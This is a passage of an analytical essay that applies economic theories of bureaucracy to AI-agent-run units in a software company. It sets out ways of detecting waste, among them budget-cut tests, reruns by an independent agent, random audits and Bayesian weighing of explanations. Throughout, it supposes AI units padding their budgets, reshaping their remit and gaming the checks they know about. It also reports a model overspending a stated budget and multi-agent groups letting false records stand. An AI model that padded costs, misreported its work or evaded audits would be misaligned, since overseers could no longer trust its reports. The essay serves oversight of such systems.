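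Wyckoff predicted the opposite. As a sponsor gets richer, the curve relating slack to budget moves outwards and becomes steeper, so a bureau has to give up less budget for each extra dollar of slack. His intuition was that a sponsor tolerates a given percentage increase more easily in slack than in the total budget, because slack is a small part of the total. For example, a 10% rise in the salaries of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is easier to get than a 10% rise in the Pentagon's budget.

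Rising costs could outweigh this effect, so Wyckoff compared the two for defence, the largest American bureau. His result holds if the growth rate of the sponsor's income, divided by the growth rate of costs, exceeds the bureau's share of that income. The American economy had grown by about 3.1% a year, while the relative cost of public services had risen by at most 2.5%, a ratio of more than 1. Defence had never taken more than 15% of national income since the war. He concluded that federal bureaus had probably moved close to pure slack-seeking. He also argued that sponsors would increasingly watch budget size and pay less attention to waste.

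Wyckoff's proof relies heavily on the assumptions that officials don't come to care relatively more about size as their opportunities grow, and that the sponsor's fallback position doesn't improve as the sponsor gets richer. He accepts that the second assumption is wrong for a city whose residents can move elsewhere. It is probably wrong for many companies too, since a richer company can more easily hire engineers or another supplier to replace the unit.

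For AI-run units, the two predictions may point the same way. If the cost of a task is falling, Baumol's disease runs in reverse, and the argument by Cullis and Jones implies that budget-maximizers will *acquire* slack. The maintenance unit reaches that point when its cost per task drops from 60 credits to 50. This would take a little over four months if task costs fell as fast as Zhu's average for tokens, but that figure is only an illustration, since task costs may be falling much faster or hardly at all. Even so, a company that audits a budget-maximizer and finds no waste shouldn't assume there will still be none a year later.

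### What a budget cut reveals

The company can also change the funding. Suppose it cuts the unit's budget by 15% and asks for the same list of tasks. Both the honest unit and the budget-maximizer were spending every credit on output, so they have to do 15% less. The slack-seeker can absorb the cut with its slack.

| Unit | Budget | Tasks | Company's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2,400 → 2,040 | 40 → 34 | 800 → 782 |
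| Budget-maximizing | 4,800 → 4,080 | 80 → 68 | 0 → 408 |
| Slack-seeking | 3,200 → 2,720 | 40 → 40 | 0 → 480 |
| Budget-maximizing, tasks cost 40 | 5,000 → 4,250 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 750 |

If the unit is honest, the test costs the company only 18 credits, because the six lost tasks were worth little more than they cost. With any of the other units, the company ends up better off. If output doesn't drop, the unit had slack, but the last row shows that a budget-maximizer with cheap tasks also has slack. If output does drop, the company can tell the honest unit from the budget-maximizer by valuing the lost tasks, which were worth about 63 credits each for the honest unit and about 26 for the budget-maximizer.

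The slack-seeker keeps doing 40 tasks only if the company requires it to. If the company cuts the funding but doesn't fix the number of tasks, the unit does better to offer about 32 tasks, which are just worth the 2,720 credits, and keep about 770 credits of slack. A more careful unit might drop exactly six tasks, as an honest one would, because a unit that absorbs one cut easily can expect another, which economists call the ratchet effect. A fall in output is therefore weak evidence that a unit is honest, and the company should give the dropped tasks to an independent agent to find out what they would have cost.

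The company can run a version of this test that no government could, because it can copy an AI-run unit. It can run two copies on the same month's tickets, one with the full budget and one with 15% less, and compare the results. Neither copy needs to be told about the other. The gateway has to enforce the lower limit, because the model that Nabi and colleagues tested exceeded its budget when it was only told the limit.

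The tasks a unit drops can reveal as much as the number it drops. An office that wants its funding restored may cut the service that people will miss most. Americans call this the Washington Monument ploy, from the idea that a park service short of money would close its most famous attraction first. The maintenance unit could stop answering engineers' questions, which everyone would soon notice, and go on tidying up old tests. Dropping six tasks would save 360 credits, but the company would lose 582 credits of value if the unit dropped its six most valuable tasks and 378 if it dropped the six least valuable.

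To detect this, the company can ask the unit to rank its tasks by importance a few weeks before announcing the cut, then compare the ranking with what the unit drops. A mismatch isn't proof, because the most visible service may also be the most expensive or the quickest to stop. It also doesn't distinguish a budget-maximizer from a slack-seeker, since both would like the money back.

A reshaping unit would use the cut to drop work it doesn't like. The month's work consists of 28 routine tasks and 12 design tasks, so a unit that dropped six at random would drop about four routine ones and two design ones. If all six are routine, that is some reason for suspicion, but it would happen by chance about one time in ten. It would happen by chance in two cuts running about one time in a hundred. The company should also check whether the routine tasks were the least valuable, because an honest unit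 would then have dropped them too.

Real managers have faced a cut like this in an experiment. *Developing a test of economic theories of bureaucracy* (Walker, 1995) reports usable answers from 43 managers at Pittsburgh's public transport agency, collected in August 1994. The managers first responded to 41 statements, for example that public servants are burdened by too many rules. They then divided the agency's budget on a computer three times: at its existing size, after a 20% rise and after a 20% cut.

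Walker worked out how an official would answer each statement according to Niskanen, Dunleavy and the sociologist Marshall Meyer, who thought that officials mainly want more organisation and control. A manager fitted a theory if they gave the predicted answer to at least 29 of the statements. Of the 43 managers, 36 fitted Dunleavy's theory, 13 Meyer's and two Niskanen's, with some fitting more than one. The cut-off of 29 is questionable because Walker's test assumes that a correct theory predicts every answer with certainty, so a single wrong answer should refute it. Dunleavy's predictions also vary with rank, which may make them easier to match.

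The budget game supports Niskanen more than Walker acknowledges. In the published results for the existing budget, 29 of the 43 managers gave their own division more money, nine left its budget unchanged and only five cut it, although Walker concludes that many moved money away from their own divisions. All four marketing managers at least doubled marketing's budget.

The results for the 20% rise and the 20% cut need correcting first. Walker's table seems to have these figures one column out, since the amounts under planning are about six times planning's budget and match those for transit operations. This undermines Walker's claim that managers favoured planning and marketing in those rounds. Once the columns are corrected, transit operations lost an average of about 16% in the 20% cut, so the other divisions together must have lost roughly a quarter. Most of these managers worked in the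 other divisions, yet they protected the buses and trams that passengers would miss.

This is the reverse of the Washington Monument ploy, and it doesn't fit Dunleavy's expectation that officials will give up running services. But Dunleavy's prediction is mainly about senior staff, and only three of the managers described themselves as senior. The cut was also imaginary, and the ploy makes sense only if someone who might restore the money is watching.

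## Reaching a verdict when several explanations fit

Suppose the software company has run two tests on its maintenance unit. In the first, an independent agent redid a sample of tasks for 60 credits each, where the unit had used 80. In the second, computing got cheaper, and the unit's price per task fell by only half as much as the true cost. A slack-seeking unit would produce both results, but so might a unit with wasteful habits, vague instructions or a manager who likes to see agents busy. The company should check these more ordinary explanations before it accuses the unit, since most of them are easy to check.

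### Hard tickets and vague ones

The tickets may have got harder, but engineers' impressions of difficulty are a poor way to find out. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight leading models attempt each of 500 real software problems four times. Experts had already estimated how long each problem would take a professional developer. Their estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens the agents used, and 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

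A few impossible tickets can also make a month expensive. All eight models failed the same 100 problems and solved the same 230 others. They generally used more tokens on the problems they failed, but the increase varied by model. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens, while Kimi-K2 used about two million. To check whether harder tickets caused a rise in costs, the company can give the independent agent some tickets from a cheap month and some from an expensive one. If the agent's costs rise in the same proportion as the unit's, harder tickets probably caused the rise.

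The unit used 80 credits on the same tickets that another agent finished for 60. The tickets' difficulty can't explain the gap, but the habits of the unit's model might. Bai and colleagues found that some models used more tokens than others on both solvable and unsolvable problems, and that agents in the most expensive runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. These agents did so even though they had no budget to defend. To test this explanation, the company could run the unit on a different model for a few weeks and change nothing else. If the waste disappears, it came from the old model, but the test won't show whether the cause was inefficient habits or a trained tendency to pad its budget.

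Vague tickets can add about as much to costs as the slack in the running example. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* reports 2,700 runs of one model on five software problems, described in varying detail. Cutting a full description to a bare statement of what the user wanted raised spending by 29.7% on average, with no clear effect on how often the model succeeded. At that rate, a 60-credit task would cost about 78 credits. On one problem, the increase was 115%.

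Longer tickets aren't always cheaper, though. Leaving out sections such as the edge cases or the assumptions slightly lowered the cost. The most useful section gave concrete examples of what the fix had to do. Without those examples, the model took 20% more steps when set to think briefly, but only 2% more when set to think as much as possible.

In the company's rerun, the independent agent worked from the same tickets as the unit and still needed only 60 credits, so vague tickets can't be the whole explanation unless that agent handles them better. The company can test this by having an engineer rewrite a sample of tickets more clearly and giving both versions to both agents. If the unit's costs fall close to the other agent's on the rewritten tickets, the company can save money by writing clearer tickets.

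George Sivulka, who runs the AI company Hebbia, thinks bad instructions are the main reason companies waste tokens, and describes agents that call themselves repeatedly to make up for them. He estimates that one employee in a hundred knows how to give an AI system the context it needs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'You just hired a million bad employees'*). His estimate is a guess from someone who sells AI products, so the controlled experiment is much better evidence.

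### When people want the tokens used

Someone other than the agents may benefit from high token use. In 2026, several technology companies encouraged staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by the tokens they used. Together they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*), and The Decoder reports that some left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Amazon had a leaderboard too, and some of its staff reportedly gave the company's AI tool trivial tasks to climb it.

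Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* that both companies dropped the rankings after staff had set agents to useless tasks. The reason is less clear in Meta's case. According to Fortune (2026), the notice on the closed leaderboard cited leaked data, and Meta said the employee had taken the leaderboard down voluntarily.

A supervisor can greatly increase an agent's token use without any change in the agent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated this by having one model supervise another on a set of real software problems. Agents used about 21,100 tokens each under supervisors who kept asking for more work, and about 9,400 under supervisors who wanted a correct result at low cost. The agents solved 48.8% of the problems under the first kind of supervisor and 48.2% under the second. If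 the maintenance unit's manager behaved like the first kind, the unit's records would show a great deal of slack.

To test this explanation, the company needs to know who asked for each piece of work and what targets or bonuses that person had at the time. If most of the waste is in tasks that a few people requested, and it began when a leaderboard was introduced, the agents are unlikely to be the cause.

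High token use alone doesn't show that anyone is gaming a target. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, a software company with no token target. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, those at the 90th percentile of token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. When engineers used twice their usual tokens in a week, they made only about 10% more commits.

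Some of the difference may be useful work that never becomes a commit. In a separate survey at the same company, technical staff had used the coding agent they assessed for research, planning or another non-coding task in 89% of cases. New models matter too, since token use was about 45% higher for the same number of commits in weeks on a newly released one. Agarwal and colleagues recommend recording token use by task, as the maintenance unit's log does.

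The people with a reason to use more tokens may also work for a supplier. *The Harness Effect* (2026) defines "token maxing" as successive versions of an AI system using more tokens per task while getting less extra quality per token than the system's average so far. This makes sense for developers whose employer judges them on quality while someone else pays for the tokens.

Suppose a new version of the maintenance unit's software raises its success rate from 80% to 84% and its token use from 600,000 to 800,000 per task. The old version got about 13 percentage points of success for every 100,000 tokens, while the extra tokens add only two points per 100,000. That counts as token maxing, but it isn't necessarily waste. The extra tokens cost 20 credits per task, or 2,000 per hundred tasks, so the four additional successes are worth buying if each is worth more than 500 credits. The company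 should therefore check whether the apparent waste began with a software update and, if so, whether the update was worth its price.

### When the group does what no agent intended

A group of agents may also produce a result that none of them was aiming for. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with groups whose members had different roles, communicated with each other and shared a goal. They used 12 tasks in which the business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a client proposal in a case modelled on a real American enforcement action. In the other two, a software team built either a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

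In one consultancy task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers were often poor or from minorities. A single agent refused to target these customers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. A group of agents proposed to find customers in low-income areas and keep them refinancing, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Shen and colleagues reported these scores in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog in April 2026.

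Refusals explain only part of the difference. On the original seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups, and still scored 2.27 points higher with every refusal excluded. An AI model had done the scoring, so people also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from, and they too rated the groups' proposals as less ethical.

The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, did them without considering the wider problem. Some agents did raise ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without comparing it with their own work.

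The effect depends heavily on the model. Working in a group lowered the ethics score on the consultancy tasks by 0.48 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with Claude Opus 4.1, but by only about 0.05 with the newer Opus 4.5. On the news recommender, the gap was 0.14 with both models. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Across a sample of 90 consultancy groups of different sizes and structures, the structure made little difference.

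*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an experiment in a virtual company called Helios Field Services. Five agents, with jobs such as finance controller and engineering lead, had to handle an outage at an important customer. The finance agent wrote about the timing of a release without mentioning that somebody had decided to hold an approval. The engineering agent built on that account and left out the hold altogether. The operations agent then updated the work order. By the sixth round, the company's records no longer contained the cause.

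All five agents received decisive evidence in about the fifth round but didn't correct the records. They left the outage clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough that the customer was owed a credit. An agent working alone in the same scenario didn't make this mistake. The experimenter had tried several other set-ups in which the problem didn't appear, so the result shows that it can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

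Neither experiment measured what the agents spent or required them to negotiate a budget. The sepsis task included the cost of treatment, but that was the hospital's money. Applying the results to the maintenance unit is therefore a guess. An instruction to save money might get lost when one agent divides up the work, as ethical constraints did. A group whose main goal was low cost might instead pursue it too hard and do careless work.

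A false cost estimate could also develop the way the false record at Helios did. One agent might note that it ran the tests 12 times because a server kept failing. Another might shorten this to "repeated compatibility tests", and a third might then allow for 12 test runs in every quote. The quotes would be too high, although no agent meant to raise them.

To check whether splitting the work between agents is causing the waste, the company can give the same tickets to a single agent that uses the unit's model and instructions. If the waste disappears, the split probably caused it, and the messages between the agents may show where an instruction or a fact got lost. If the model learned in training to build in slack, the single agent should mostly do the same.

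### Putting probabilities on the explanations

None of these checks is likely to be conclusive, but the company can combine the results by assigning probabilities to them. The numbers below are invented, because nobody seems to have measured how often AI-run units behave in these ways. "Ordinary inefficiency" here covers every explanation in which the unit isn't serving itself, including hard tickets, vague instructions, rewards for staff and accidents of group work.

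The company starts by giving ordinary inefficiency a probability of 85% and each of the three self-serving behaviours 5%. It then estimates how likely each result is under each explanation. A rerun would usually expose a slack-seeker, so the probability of a cheaper rerun is 0.9 if the unit is seeking slack. A budget-maximizer has slack only if its costs are low, so the probability under that explanation is 0.1. A unit reshaping its remit is as likely to be inefficient as any other, so the probability is 0.3 under both reshaping and ordinary inefficiency.

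| Explanation | At the start | Chance of a cheaper rerun | After the rerun | Chance of half pass-through | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inefficiency | 85% | 0.3 | 79.7% | 0.2 | 56.5% |
| Budget-maximizing | 5% | 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.05 | 0.3% |
| Slack-seeking | 5% | 0.9 | 14.1% | 0.8 | 39.9% |
| Reshaping | 5% | 0.3 | 4.7% | 0.2 | 3.3% |

To update the probabilities, the company multiplies each starting figure by the chance of the result, then divides by the sum of the four products. For the rerun, the sum is

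0.85 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.255 + 0.005 + 0.045 + 0.015 = 0.320

and the probability of slack-seeking is

0.045 ÷ 0.320 = 14%

The price test gives another set of chances, by which the company multiplies the same four products:

0.255 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.05 + 0.045 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.051 + 0.00025 + 0.036 + 0.003 = 0.09025

0.036 ÷ 0.09025 = 40%

The unit has failed two tests that slack-seekers usually fail, yet ordinary inefficiency is still the more likely explanation. Together, the two results are 12 times as likely from a slack-seeker as from an ordinary inefficient unit, but before the tests ordinary inefficiency was 17 times as likely as slack-seeking. If the company had initially given each self-serving behaviour a 1% probability instead of 5%, the probability of slack-seeking would now be only 11%.

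The calculation assumes that, under any one explanation, the result of one test doesn't change the probability of the other. For example, if the unit is merely inefficient, a cheaper rerun doesn't make half pass-through any more likely. That assumption is doubtful because the company uses the independent agent to estimate both the minimum cost and how far that cost fell. If the agent happened to be unusually good at these tickets, both results could be misleading. If an inefficient unit that failed the rerun had a 0.5 chance of failing the price test, rather than 0.2, the probability of slack-seeking after both tests would be 22% instead of 40%.

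The assumption also fails for budget-maximizers. Those with slack pass on little or none of a fall in cost, so the cheaper rerun should change what the company expects from the price test. This hardly matters here, because the probability of budget-maximizing had already fallen to 1.6%. Even if such a unit were certain to pass on half of a fall in cost, the probability of slack-seeking would still be 38%.

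### Why the explanation matters for the remedy

Niskanen ended his 1968 article with three ways to make public services more efficient: letting bureaus compete, rewarding senior officials for reducing budgets while keeping output the same, and paying private firms to do the work. In the maintenance unit, each would curb some behaviours but could encourage others.

| Remedy | Behaviour it would curb | What it could encourage |
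|---|---|---|
| Rival units | Slack-seeking and budget-maximizing | Reshaping, if the units divide the tickets between themselves |
| Rewards for smaller budgets at fixed output | Slack-seeking, and budget-maximizing if the company sets the right output | Reshaping, by passing on expensive tickets; careless work |
| Contracting out | Budget-maximizing and slack-seeking, if suppliers compete | Reshaping; high prices, if there is only one supplier |

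Competition works even if the rival isn't very efficient. Suppose a second unit offers to do any number of tasks for 70 credits each. The company could gain 450 credits by buying 30 tasks from it, so it will refuse any offer from the first unit that leaves it with less. A slack-seeker's slack falls from 800 credits to 350, and a budget-maximizer can do about 66 tasks instead of 80. If the rival charged 60 credits, all the slack would disappear and the budget-maximizer would do 40 tasks.

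Niskanen wanted something like antitrust rules to stop bureaus from dividing the work among themselves. The company has the same reason to assign tickets itself, because otherwise each unit could keep the work it prefers and leave the rest to the other. Niskanen also complained that reformers keep merging bureaus with similar output, which removes the competition. If the real problem is vague tickets, a rival unit that gets the same tickets may waste just as much.

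Niskanen's example of a reward was to raise the salaries of a bureau's top 5% when it produces the same outputs on a smaller budget. For an AI-run unit, the company would have to apply the reward through the agents' training or instructions, or to the manager who looks after them. The company also has to work out the right output separately. If it rewards a budget-maximizer for doing its usual 80 tasks more cheaply, the company is still buying twice as many tasks as it should.

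The company also has to fix the mix of tasks. Suppose half of the 40 tasks need 40 credits each and half need 80, for a total of 2,400. A unit that replaced ten of the 80-credit tasks with 40-credit ones would still do 40 tasks but use only 2,000 credits, so it would earn the reward by changing its remit.

Rewards for low cost may damage difficult work in particular. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the agents with cost-conscious supervisors solved nearly as many problems overall as the others, but only 25.0% of the hardest ones, compared with 39.8%. A manager who looked only at the overall success rate would have missed this. (The supervisors were following instructions, so the experiment shows what such behaviour does and not whether a reward would produce it.)

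Xu and colleagues therefore combine a share of the value of good work with a fine for approving bad work. They set the fine so that

Chance of an audit × fine = damage from a faulty result

If a faulty fix costs the company 200 credits and the company audits one fix in ten, the fine should be 2,000 credits. The fine would have to fall on someone who cares about being fined, such as an outside supplier.

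Contracting out replaces a unit that might want a large budget with a firm that wants a profit. If several firms compete, the price should fall towards the minimum cost. A single supplier would charge too much and produce too little. In Niskanen's numerical example, a private monopoly produces half as much as a competitive industry but creates about 75% as much total gain, while a bureau creates about 55%.

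If a unit is reshaping its remit, contracting out may finish what the unit started. Niskanen would have kept only the agencies that award contracts and review the results, which is close to the small policy office that Dunleavy's senior officials wanted. If the maintenance unit has been sending back routine fixes, and the company gives them to a contractor and asks the unit to supervise, the unit has shed the work with the company's approval. But a unit can also lose work it wanted to keep, as New Zealand's labour department did, so the company should find out who has been moving the tickets before it contracts the work out.

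### When the unit knows what the company measures

People change their behaviour when they think someone is measuring it, even without an official reward. Amazon told its staff that token use wouldn't count in their performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several worried managers were watching it anyway. A measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, a general problem that economists call Goodhart's law.

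An AI-run unit may learn about the tests from the documents and messages it reads. If a unit seeking slack knows that the company reruns only library updates, it would do those efficiently and pad its bug fixes. The same pattern could develop without planning if the company keeps replacing the models and instructions that score badly. Such a company will end up with units that score well on its chosen measures, whether or not their other work has improved.

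The experiment at Helios gives some reason to think that obvious tests are less informative. The agents were cautious in early versions, where the scenario plainly tested whether they would lie about a cause. They went wrong only when the experimenter made the situation less obvious.

A clean result should therefore count for less if the unit could have recognised the test. With the invented numbers above, a rerun that finds no waste lowers the probability of slack-seeking from 5% to 0.7% if a slack-seeker passes the test only 10% of the time, but only to 3.6% if knowing about the test lets it pass half the time.

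The company can reduce the problem by waiting until the unit has finished its tasks, then choosing some at random from every kind of work to test, and by keeping the details out of files that the agents can read. The problem matters less if doing good work is the easiest way to do well on a measure. A unit that expects that any of its tasks could be rerun and compared on both cost and quality may find it easiest to do all of them well and cheaply. A target for total tokens is easier to meet in unhelpful ways, such as handing more of the checking to human engineers.

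### Acting before the motive is clear

The company can often fix the problem without knowing why it happened. If the rerun is right, the company pays 800 credits a month more than the work needs, whether the unit is seeking slack or just has bad habits. Offering 65 credits a task would save 600 credits on 40 tasks and leave a small margin for error in the rerun. If the tasks do need 80 credits, the company will soon see unfinished tickets and can raise the price again. Similarly, it can stop buying tasks worth less than they cost, and take back tickets that the unit passed on at a higher price.

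This argument applies to measured harm, which high spending alone doesn't show. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month, according to Rogelberg. The JetBrains study suggests that such a limit would also stop useful work. The heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, but at most 36% of their use was unrelated to the week's commits, a smaller share than for lighter users. A limit based on what an independent agent needed for the same accepted result is less likely to stop useful work.

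Motive matters when the company decides whether to give the unit wider permissions or use the same model elsewhere. It also affects whether a fix lasts. Better tickets or a different model should remove ordinary waste for good, but a unit seeking slack would have a reason to recover it in other work. A few months after the change, the company should test a new random sample of the unit's work. If the waste has moved from library updates to bug fixes, and neither the tickets nor the model can account for the shift, slack-seeking becomes considerably more likely.
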